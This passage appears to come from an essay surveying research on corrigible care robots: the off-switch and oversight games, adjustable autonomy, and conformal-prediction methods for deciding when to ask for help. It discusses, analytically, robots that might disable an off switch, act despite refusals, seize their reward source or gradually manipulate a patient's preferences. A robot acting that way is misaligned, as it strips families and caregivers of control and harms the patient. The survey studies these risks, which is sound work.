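Russell proposes that the robot should pursue people's preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat human behaviour (choices, requests, commands and even inaction) as evidence about them. The robot would then treat the mobility score as one more piece of evidence, suggesting that the designers wanted the patient to stay steady on his feet. Arranging flattering footage would raise the score without making the patient steadier, so the robot would gain nothing by it.

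Cohen's argument about agents that seize control of their own reward applies less directly to a robot that is unsure what people want. This robot would maximise how well things go for the people it serves. It never observes that directly, and taking over the source of a reward signal would only leave it worse informed about it.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a game with two players, a person and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. It consists of:

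- the possible states of the world, s, and the actions open to each player, aᴴ for the person and aᴿ for the robot
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions
- a reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which is the same for both players and depends on θ, a description of what the person wants
- starting probabilities for the states and for the values of θ, which both players know, and a discount factor γ

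Only the person observes θ. Both players try to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, so the robot works towards a goal that it has to discover.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, assuming that the person is doing the task as well as possible. A robot that learned this way from a person making morning coffee might adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself. Designers can easily fix that by giving the robot the goal of getting coffee for the person. A harder problem is that doing a task efficiently is often a poor way to teach it. The robot would learn more if the person showed it where the spare coffee is and if it asked what the button with the steam symbol does. In an assistance game, both players receive the same reward, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask, without a separate bonus for either.

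In an example from the same paper, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with no idea of these values would take this as a sign of a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.04 at first but gains 3.2 from the robot's work.

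Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the present state and its beliefs about θ. A robot that spends months in one home therefore has much less to store than if it had to keep a record of everything that has happened. But it must still work out how each action might change its own later beliefs, and for years researchers managed this only in small games with about ten possible goals.

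Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) got much further in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft without seeing the design, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong. AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, then searches ahead through those predictions. With a simulated partner, it built 27% of the design and cut the number of blocks the partner had to place or break from 200 to 158. It also learned from corrections. After it had built some walls too high and its partner broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. Human players also needed fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant.

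This is good evidence that a machine can plan usefully while unsure of the goal. But the setting was forgiving, because a misplaced block lost one point, either player could break it, and the design stayed the same throughout. The assistant also relied on an accurate model of how people build, and a comparable model of how someone with dementia behaves would be much harder to get.

### The off-switch game

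In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a single decision to model when a robot has a reason to let a person stop it. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is U, which only the person knows. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

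| Robot's choice | Value if the person would switch it off | Value if the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Announce and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The action in the game could be a single movement or a schedule for the next three months, so the game is relevant to long-term strategy.

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of value U, and let E denote an average over the robot's beliefs. Waiting is worth E[π(U)U]. The best alternative is worth E[U] or 0, whichever is larger. The robot's incentive to defer is therefore

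Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action unless U is negative. Compared with acting at once, waiting then avoids every loss, because the person vetoes the bad actions. Compared with switching off, it keeps every gain. The incentive is the smaller of these two advantages:

Δ = min( P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] )

Neither quantity can be negative. So if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad (Theorem 1). The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, since waiting keeps the chance of a gain.

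The theorem is a case of a familiar result about the value of information. Free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, because a rational decision-maker can always ignore it. The person's answer is free information about whether U is above or below zero. A robot that aims to do what is best for the person therefore has the same reason to keep its off switch as a surgeon has to look at an available test result before operating.

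### A schedule that replaces breakfast

Suppose the care robot has worked out a three-month schedule that puts exercise on Tuesday and Thursday mornings, when the couple usually have a long breakfast. It estimates a 0.7 probability that they would welcome the change, which would make the schedule worth +5, and a 0.3 probability that those breakfasts matter more to them than exercise, which would make it worth −8. The spouse knows which is true.

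| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Start the schedule without asking | 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Ask a spouse who always answers correctly | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5 |

Asking gains 2.4 over acting, which is exactly the expected loss that the veto prevents.

Now suppose the spouse answers wrongly with probability e, whether the schedule is good or bad. Waiting is worth

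0.7 × 5 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 8 × e = 3.5 − 5.9e

Waiting is worth more than acting at once, which is worth 1.1, only while e is below about 0.41. When e is 0.5, the spouse's choice is no better than a coin toss, and waiting is worth 0.55, half as much as acting at once.

The robot has no incentive to defer when the person's choice carries no information about U. In that case, π(U) is some constant p and waiting is worth p × E[U]. That value always lies between 0 and E[U], so the robot can do at least as well by picking the better of acting and switching off. Being switched off by such a person gives the robot no information about whether the action was good, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare it to being struck by lightning.

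People rarely block good schedules and approve bad ones at equal rates. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula that treats the two errors separately. If a tired spouse approves every schedule, waiting is worth 3.5 − 2.4 = 1.1, the same as acting. If the spouse catches half of the bad schedules and still approves the good ones, waiting is worth 2.3. If the spouse refuses everything, waiting is worth nothing and the robot has an incentive to start the schedule anyway. That incentive is troubling in a home, where a person who keeps refusing may simply not want a robot rearranging the week.

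### Doubt and reliable judgement

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing it. When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the balance between its doubt and the person's judgement takes a simple form:

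Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π′(U) is how steeply the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. The other term is what the person's judgement adds, which is large only when the robot is quite unsure and approval depends closely on the action's value. A robot that is certain defers only to a person who never errs, so the incentive to defer can fade as the robot learns.

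The judgment of the patient with early dementia falls between a toddler's and a perfectly rational adult's. He knows better than anyone whether he enjoys those breakfasts, but he is unreliable about whether he has taken his tablets. A robot would need to estimate his reliability separately for each kind of question, and it could easily underestimate him.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that keeping a robot permanently unsure, so that it always asks, makes it less useful. In their simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness most when it had many actions to choose from. A three-month care schedule has an enormous number of variants, so a robot with exaggerated uncertainty would be poor at choosing which one to propose.

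### What a refusal teaches

A refusal can also improve the next plan. If the spouse errs one time in ten and turns down the morning schedule, the probability that the schedule was good falls from 70% to 21%. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general method for such inferences. The robot first identifies the options the person was choosing between, such as pressing the off switch or leaving it alone. It then works out what it would do under each option. If the person presses the switch, it stands still from that moment on; otherwise, it finishes what it was doing. Pressing the switch is therefore evidence that standing still was better.

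The strength of the evidence depends on how reliably people choose the better option. Jeon and colleagues assume that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its value. On one setting of that rule, a person who gains two points from stopping the robot presses the switch 88% of the time, and one who loses two points presses it 12% of the time. A single press then multiplies the odds of the first case over the second by about seven. The form of feedback is also evidence, because a person who reaches for the switch has chosen not to ask the robot to slow down a little.

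Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may get the options wrong. If the spouse switched the robot off because the phone rang, the robot would draw a false conclusion about exercise.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that a robot can misread ordinary actions so badly that the person cannot correct it. In their example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person wants the shape with both remaining blocks at the side, but the robot starts out 75% sure that the person wants the other shape, which has one at the side and one on top.

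The person puts a block at the side. A robot that reads actions literally treats this as the only sensible move for the wanted shape, but as one of two equally sensible moves for the other. Its belief in the wanted shape rises from 25% to 40%, so it still thinks the other shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. Starting with a block on top would not have helped the person, because that move is wrong for the wanted shape. Whenever the robot begins more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop it from finishing that shape.

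To fix this, the robot should treat the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so a block at the side must mean they don't want it. The person can then correct the robot whatever it believed at the start. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac can compute the solution efficiently only for games in which each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty.

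Unlike the person in the block game, the spouse at home can say no. The problem is more serious for a patient who communicates mostly through actions, such as pushing away an exercise band. He may also be the least likely to choose his actions carefully to signal what he wants, so it is unclear how much the remedy would help him.

### What the off-switch result assumes

The game is played once, and the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether the action is worth taking. A care robot has many other sources, since it watches the couple all day.

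*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the result also assumes the robot is already trying to serve the person, and calls building such an agent a difficult open problem. Uncertainty about what people want offers no protection if training has given the robot a different aim. A robot that wanted a tidy kitchen and was unsure how the spouse felt about it would have no reason to ask. Other researchers are therefore looking for ways to make shutdown safe that do not rely on uncertainty about the goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or longer time.

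The basic assistance game assumes that the person's preferences, θ, never change, which is its most important assumption for planning over months. Russell lists changing preferences among the unsolved problems, and asks whether a machine should serve the person's present preferences, their preferences some years from now, or an average of the two. He also warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A care robot could do this by offering a patient slightly more television each week until he no longer asked to go out. The patient would then approve of how he spent his days, so he would not press the off switch.

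### The Oversight Game

Asking also takes up people's time, which the off-switch game leaves out. In the breakfast example, with a spouse who errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 2.91. The robot should therefore ask only if the interruption reduces that value by less than 1.81. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes the burden of asking in a game with many steps. It starts with an agent whose existing policy stays fixed and adds a layer that decides when a person gets a say. At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses whether to play (go ahead) or ask. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust or oversee.

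| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The person can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, a person who chooses to oversee the agent cannot stop it if it acts without asking. They chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention is impossible or impractical, so safety depends on whether the agent chooses to ask. The rule is useful for studying incentives, but a care robot should have a stop button that works whatever the robot has decided.

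Their agent does not need to be unsure what people want. It asks because of a reward that it shares with the person:

R = −λ × [unsafe action] − c₁ × [agent asks] − c₂ × [person oversees]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty λ is large, while the penalties c₁ for a question and c₂ for attention are small.

The main guarantee is that if an agent switches from asking to playing in some situation and does at least as well after the switch, the person does no worse. This requires two conditions. First, the game must be a Markov potential game, which means that whenever either player changes behaviour, that player's gain equals the change in a single common score. Second, the person must get no private benefit from being asked beyond what the common score already counts, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. The guarantee follows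 because the agent does not lose by playing, so the common score does not fall. The person's value is the common score plus a private remainder, and the second condition ensures that the remainder does not fall either.

If the two players have identical rewards, both conditions hold automatically, but the guarantee is then nearly trivial, because whatever benefits one benefits the other. The hard part is writing a reward that captures what the family cares about, including a list of unsafe actions. The ask-burden assumption might also fail in a home, where a spouse may like being asked because the questions keep them involved in the patient's care. A robot that stopped asking could then save itself effort while leaving the spouse worse off.

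Overman and Bayati prove weaker guarantees for when the conditions fail. If the agent's and the person's total values never differ by more than δ, the person is sure to benefit only when the agent gains more than 2δ by playing. If each player's reward stays within κ of a common reward at every step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent switches to playing. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the planning horizon in steps, the possible loss grows in proportion to how far ahead the players look. With γ = 0.99 and a mismatch of 0.1 per step, the bound is 40. In one of their experiments, the penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 for a question, so a per-step mismatch equal to the penalty for one question allows a loss almost as large as the penalty for an unsafe action.

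That experiment used a simulated grid. The agent had learned an efficient route before the researchers put lava across it. The simulated person could recognise danger but didn't know the way to the goal, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. During training, the violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, and the intervention rate fell from about 50% to 28%.

The other experiment used 144 tasks for software assistants, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the request did not say for how long. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones. A second language model played the person and oversaw the agent at almost exactly the same points. The experiment shows that two programs can learn when to consult each other, but it does not show whether a tired person would be paying attention when a robot asked.

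### What operators keep

In both games the machine proposes and the person corrects. The robot, rather than the therapist, would propose the number of sessions, the exercises and when to change them. The therapist and the couple would answer its questions or stop it, which is much less work than writing the plan. But their answers are informative only if they can judge a schedule they did not write, which may be based on months of observations that only the robot has.

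The people a robot serves may also disagree with each other. The off-switch game has one person with one value for U, whereas the therapist may approve a schedule that the patient hates. Russell lists how a machine should weigh several people's interests as an open problem. Until someone solves it, the family, not the robot, has to decide whose refusal is final.

Russell also worries that people who let machines manage their affairs will gradually lose the ability to do so themselves. After the robot has planned every week for a year, the spouse may still have the right to reject a new schedule but no longer know the routine well enough to see what is wrong with it.

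## The view that control should shift with the robot's measured confidence

Many roboticists reject any fixed division of work between people and robots, because some tasks need a person's involvement more than others. A spouse who has lost track of the weekly routine, for example, needs practice at planning it but gains nothing from approving every load of laundry. These roboticists would let the robot act alone where it has proved reliable and call on a person elsewhere, so the division would differ between tasks and change over time.

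Bakirtzis, Chiou and Theodorou (2024), in *Negotiating Control*, call this arrangement variable autonomy and describe the drawbacks of doing without it. Operators still steer some robots entirely by hand in extreme environments, such as under water, and so forgo the benefits of automation. A robot that always acts alone keeps pursuing a fixed reward in situations its designers never considered.

In *Learning When to Ask for Help*, Igbinedion and Karaman (2023) started with a simulated robot that could already navigate and trained a small second network to decide at each step whether the robot should continue or hand control to a person. In a virtual copy of a university building that was new to the robot, it reached its goal in 7% of 14 runs on its own. It succeeded 93% of the time when a person steered about 23% of the way.

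The designer chose a penalty for asking, which affected how often the robot asked. In another set of unfamiliar buildings, where a route-planning program served as the expert, the robot alone succeeded 52% of the time. With no penalty, it succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert steered 71% of the way. A moderate penalty gave 91% success with 30% steering, and a heavy one gave 62% with 13%. Somebody had to decide how much of a person's time each success was worth, since this could not be determined from the robot's confidence.

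### Learning which level of autonomy fits

Adjustable autonomy is a machine's ability to change how much it does alone while it carries out a plan. Researchers had studied it for about two decades when Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, proposed a system that learns from people's reactions how much independence suits each situation. Their main example has four levels:

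| Level | What the person does | Example in the home | What the robot can learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | The spouse helps the patient out of the bath | Nothing |
| Verified | Approves each action first | The robot asks before it heats soup | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | The robot walks the patient to the kitchen while the spouse stands by | Whether the spouse takes over |
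| Unsupervised | Nothing | The robot folds laundry | Nothing |

The robot chooses an action and a level of autonomy together to minimize expected cost, which includes the person's effort. Suppose that approving a walk to the kitchen takes the spouse 2 points of effort, standing by takes 1, and stepping in to steady the patient takes 6 more. If the spouse has to step in with probability p, supervising the walk takes 1 + 6p points on average, which is less than the 2 points for approval only when p is below one in six. The robot starts with a guess at p and refines it after each supervised walk.

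Designers also list the levels that the robot may use for each action in each situation. The robot can try another level only if a person agrees, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. They prove that the robot will eventually settle on the most efficient level for every action, however wrong its first guesses about the person were. The proof requires that the robot keeps meeting every situation, that the person's reactions follow a stable pattern, and that the person will allow each level on the way to the most efficient one.

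In one simulation, a delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors on a campus where the meaning of a door's colour varied between buildings, so only people's reactions could teach it which doors it was allowed to open. On its first trip along a fixed route, it asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions. By trip 150, it performed 87.5% of its actions unsupervised, left the rest to a person and no longer asked for approval. This took about 275 reactions, or about 375 when the routes varied. In another simulation, a car that had to pass an obstacle in its lane used the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 reactions.

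Competence in this scheme depends on both the robot and the person, because Basich and colleagues define it as the most efficient level of autonomy given how that person reacts. An anxious spouse who takes over every walk will keep the robot at a low level even if it would never let the patient fall. A trusting spouse might move a clumsy robot to a higher level.

The robot can also misread sensible reactions. Basich and colleagues imagine a robot that can push doors open but not pull them, and cannot tell the two kinds apart. If a person approves only the push doors, the answers look random to the robot, and it may end up with little autonomy. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) suggests treating such apparent randomness as a sign that people are using information the robot lacks. A care robot might learn this way that the spouse allows walks only when the patient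 has slept well.

The more serious weakness is at the top level, where nobody reacts to the robot's unsupervised actions, so it gets no evidence that its estimate is out of date. Like the therapist's old ratings, its permission to walk the patient alone could therefore remain in place after he can no longer balance. The robot's own abilities also change whenever it retrains, so Basich proposes moving the affected actions back to a more cautious level after each modification. That seems wise, although a family would have to repeat its approvals after every update.

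### Turning a model's scores into a decision to ask

A competence-aware robot learns from reactions to what it proposes or does. It would also help the robot to know before acting when its planner is likely to be wrong. This is difficult because language models can be confidently mistaken. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method that much of the later work builds on. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that turns unreliable confidence scores into a shortlist of options with a known error rate.

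1. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the program records the probability it gives to each.
3. Beforehand, people have marked the correct option in a set of example situations, called the calibration set. Each example's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
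4. The designers choose an error budget, which determines the threshold that an option must reach.
5. The robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one survives, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person, who picks an option or stops the robot.

With 19 examples and an error budget of 10%, the designers take the 18th smallest score, because (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18. If that score is 0.75, the threshold is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The spouse now says "bring him his tablets", and the robot sees two boxes on the shelf.

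| Option | Probability | Reaches 0.25? |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the blue box | 0.56 | Yes |
| Bring the white box | 0.31 | Yes |
| Bring both boxes | 0.08 | No |
| Bring the vitamins | 0.03 | No |
| An option not listed here | 0.02 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which box the spouse means. If the blue box had scored 0.90, it would have been the only option left, and the robot would have fetched it without asking.

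If the new situation comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the scores are put in order. It therefore has 18 chances in 20 of being no larger than the 18th smallest example score, in which case the correct option survives. The 18th score is the right one to use because it gives the correct option this 90% chance.

This works even with a poor model. A model that is often confidently wrong produces high scores, which lower the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the last two options. It still met their 85% target for correct plans, but it needed help 86% of the time, compared with 67% for their original model.

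Calibrating a real robot on nineteen examples is risky, because the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have collected. With an unlucky set, of the kind that turns up once in a hundred times, the correct option would survive in only about 70% of new cases. With 400 examples, the equivalent figure is about 86%. Ren and colleagues used 400 and adjusted the error budget so that 99 sets in 100 would meet the target. Labelling took them an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for plans with several steps.

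Someone still has to choose the maximum error rate. Ten per cent may be acceptable for fetching a cardigan, but for tablets taken three times a day it allows about two mistakes a week.

Plans with several steps need a different calculation because each action affects what the robot faces next and the risks accumulate. If each of ten steps had an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole plan would succeed only 35% of the time. Ren and colleagues treat a complete sequence as one example and score it by its worst step, where the model gave the correct option the lowest probability. The robot applies the resulting threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole plan. A longer plan has more chances to contain a bad step, so the threshold tends to fall and the robot tends to ask for help more often.

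The tests of KnowNo used a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes and a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The comparison method in the table adds options, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability passes a set level.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food | Rival method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
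| Toy food | No help | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Rival method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | None |

Ren and colleagues report that, across their experiments, KnowNo needed 10 to 24% less help than other robots that ask for help often. In the food test, KnowNo still asked for help at least once in 92% of trials, which would be tiring in a home.

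In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because it sometimes failed to carry out the plan. KnowNo deals mainly with uncertainty about what an instruction means, and its guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. Asking a person which box to bring doesn't prevent physical errors such as a failed grip.

### Acting, clarifying or requesting a correction

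In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) include competence uncertainty in the same calculation, using a method they call uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot's action policy proposes ten movements. A world model, which is a network trained to predict what the cameras will show, simulates the outcome of each. A vision-language model then describes each outcome in words, such as "the cup ends up in the left bin", and the program merges descriptions that mean the same thing. It adds the option "none of the above" and uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep.

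| What survives | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks the person a question |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks a person to take the controls and correct its movement |

Answering a robot's question takes a few seconds, while guiding its arm takes skill and patience, so a tired spouse would benefit from a robot that can tell which kind of help it needs.

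The vision-language model tended to be overconfident when the proposed movements were all alike. Suppose that a user asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. The model readily approves, forgetting that the user may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and combine the results:

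P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) × P(meaning | instruction)

The sum runs over all the meanings. If the model puts the chance of a left-handed user at 10%, "none of the above" now receives about 10%, and the calibrated threshold determines whether that is enough for the robot to ask.

Yuan and colleagues calibrated the system on 80 examples for a target of 85%. They then tested it on a real robot arm that had to put a cup in one of two bins, giving it 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones.

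| System | Success, clear instructions | Success, ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Action policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| With an uncalibrated model choosing the movement | 80% | 50% |
| With calibration and questions | 85% | 65% |
| After learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

Most of the gain on clear instructions came simply from having a model choose among the movements. Calibration and questions added one success in twenty on clear instructions and three in twenty on ambiguous ones, so the evidence for them is encouraging but thin. Success was slightly below the target in a simulated task and in a harder test in which a real arm inserted a block. The researchers attribute the shortfall to the world model, which is poor at predicting precise contact between objects.

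People had to intervene for about 6% of the steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, and 16% when the robot requested help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed. The gap was larger in simulation, where the figures were 5.8%, 20% and 27%. In the block task they were 5%, 6% and 26%, so there was little improvement over having a person step in at will, although that approach required constant watching.

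The corrections also improve the robot. A small extra network learns how the person's actions differed from the policy's and when to apply that difference. The robot then adds the adjustment to half of its proposed movements and leaves the rest unchanged, which helps to preserve its existing skills. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate the system afterwards because its movements have changed. A care robot that retrained every night would need to be checked against suitable examples just as often, because its stated error rate would otherwise apply only to an earlier version of the robot.

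A robot can also learn too much from a single correction. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot carrying coffee over a laptop, with a table nearby. When the user pushes the robot away from the laptop, it may learn to avoid the table as well. The paper's method tracks the robot's confidence about each preference, so the robot becomes confident about the laptop, remains unsure about the table, and can look for a correction that shows whether to avoid the table too.

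### Signs of trouble inside action models

Yuan and colleagues assume that the imagined outcomes match what would really happen and that the descriptions are correct. Other researchers have looked for competence uncertainty inside vision-language-action models, learned models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movement.

An established way to measure uncertainty is to train several copies of a model and see how much they disagree. An earlier system called SAVE used this disagreement to choose which new demonstrations to collect, and it needed at least 22% fewer demonstrations than competing methods. The drawback is the extra computation needed to train and run more than one large model.

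Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, found that a single model can be enough. They compare its internal representation of the present scene with its representations of scenes from the training demonstrations. If there were only one training scene, their uncertainty score would be approximately

u ≈ 1 − k²

where k measures similarity, from 1 for an identical scene down to almost 0 for a very different one. A similarity of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.19, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.96. The full formula does the same with thousands of scenes at once.

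On a set of simulated household tasks, this score was about as good as disagreement between two models at predicting which tasks the robot would fail and at choosing new demonstrations, and the robot could compute it up to about 50 times faster. It also worked for deciding when to hand over to a stronger policy, which stood in for a person. Separate scores for the camera images, the instruction and the position of the robot's body can indicate which of them is unfamiliar. If the camera images were unfamiliar, a care robot could ask the spouse to turn on a light rather than rephrase the request.

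Keller and colleagues point out that a score can do well on these tests mostly by separating well-practised tasks from poorly practised ones. Within a task, random variation between attempts hid much of the difference between easy and hard situations. They therefore deliberately changed the camera view, instruction or body position. Their best score then worked better than disagreement between models for choosing which attempts to hand over. However, an unfamiliar situation is not necessarily difficult. A new tablecloth may not affect how the robot picks up a glass, and the robot can still drop a glass it has handled before.

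*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) combines two signals. The system estimates how far each proposed movement might depart from what an expert would do, and the robot takes the movement with the lowest estimate. That movement may still be bad, so a separate monitor compares the model's internal state with states from normal runs and can pause the robot if the difference is too great. The calibrated bound on each departure holds for a proposed movement picked at random, which is a weaker guarantee than a bound for the movement the robot selects.

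Some signals that are easy to compute measure the wrong thing. According to *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), when a robot generates alternatives by adding small disturbances, the signals inside the policy can reflect those disturbances rather than the policy's uncertainty. That method has not yet been tested on a real robot.

### What the guarantees cover

The guarantees hold only if new situations resemble the calibration examples. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that developers generally set thresholds for detecting failure under the original conditions, even though action models are sensitive to changes after deployment. Lyu and colleagues limit their formal guarantee to the conditions in which they calibrated, and treat their results under other conditions and on hardware as experimental evidence.

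Small changes in conditions may do little harm to calibration. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, calibrated KnowNo to keep the correct option 85% of the time, then tested it on 100 tasks with new scenes and instructions. It kept the correct option in 85% of cases with GPT-4 and 80% with GPT-3.5, a shortfall that could be chance. But these were short tasks with household objects. A patient whose illness has advanced is a much bigger change, and none of these experiments tested anything like it.

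An overall success rate may also not show whether a robot asks for help at the right times. In a set of tasks that included safety hazards, KnowNo with GPT-4 kept the correct option among its candidates 84.5% of the time, almost exactly on target. But it asked for help in 51.3% of the cases where the instruction was clear, and when it acted without asking, its choice was wrong or overconfident 35.3% of the time. A spouse deciding whether to leave the robot unsupervised for the afternoon needs to know the last figure, because nobody will be there to answer its questions.

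Better reasoning helped more than calibration did. With conformal prediction still in use, having GPT-4 first consult worked examples of similar decisions reduced needless questions to 6.4% and bad choices made without asking to 21.6%. Without conformal prediction, the same approach never asked needlessly and made a bad choice in only 3.8% of the cases where it acted alone. But that version offered no guarantee, so a family would have to rely on its record in tests.

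Averages are most misleading when dangerous situations are rare. If emergencies made up 5% of the examples, a robot could meet a 90% target by handling about 95% of routine cases correctly and failing in every emergency. Designers can calibrate for emergencies separately, but they then need at least nine emergency examples for an error limit of 10%, and at least 99 for a limit of 1%. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) applies separate calibration to a milder risk, that a robot will reword an instruction when the original would have worked just as well. Its guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration examples.

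KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If the correct option stays among the robot's candidate options 90% of the time, the robot asks in 60% of cases, and a tired spouse gives one wrong answer in ten, the guaranteed success rate drops to 84%. In the off-switch game, the robot accounts for the person's error rate before it defers, but KnowNo treats every answer as correct.

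### From the next step to the next three months

A robot can be right about every step while the care plan fails. When the patient refuses his exercises, the robot may be 99% confident that he wants to be left alone today, and it may be correct. The same may be true the next day. By spring the sessions have lapsed, and the robot has never been uncertain enough to ask anyone.

Designers could try to calibrate whole plans, as Ren and colleagues did for short sequences. Each example would then be a complete three-month plan, so collecting 400 in one household would take 100 years, and even 19 would take almost five. Four hundred households could supply the examples in three months, but the result would describe the average household and might be badly wrong for a patient who was declining unusually fast. Basich raises a related problem with pooling people's reactions across many machines, since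 each person may react differently.

Calibration also requires someone who can say which answer was correct. The spouse knows which box of tablets the robot should have brought, but nobody knows for certain, even afterwards, whether five exercise sessions a week were better for this patient than three. The family sees only what happened under the plan it followed. A clinical trial could show which plan works better on average, but a therapist could use that finding just as well as a robot.

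Competence-aware learning would also be too slow. In the driving simulations that Basich describes, the car needed about 50 reactions to reach the right level. A therapist who reviewed the care plan four times a year would take more than 12 years to give that many. Meanwhile, a cautious robot would have to seek approval for each change to the plan, so people would remain in charge of the strategy.

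The robot could still measure its confidence in short-term predictions that matter to the plan, such as whether the patient will agree to exercise on Tuesday or stand up without help. If its predictions about standing started to be wrong, it could call the therapist long before anyone knew how the three-month plan had turned out.

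## The view that people should set fixed limits on what a robot may learn

A robot can learn how often its predictions fail only by watching them fail, and some failures are too rare and too serious to learn about this way. Suppose a care robot that steadies a patient on his walks would let him fall three times a year on average. It would have about one chance in twenty of getting through a year without a fall, so a first year with no falls can't rule out a rate that high. Pooled records from thousands of homes would help, but they might not apply to this patient.

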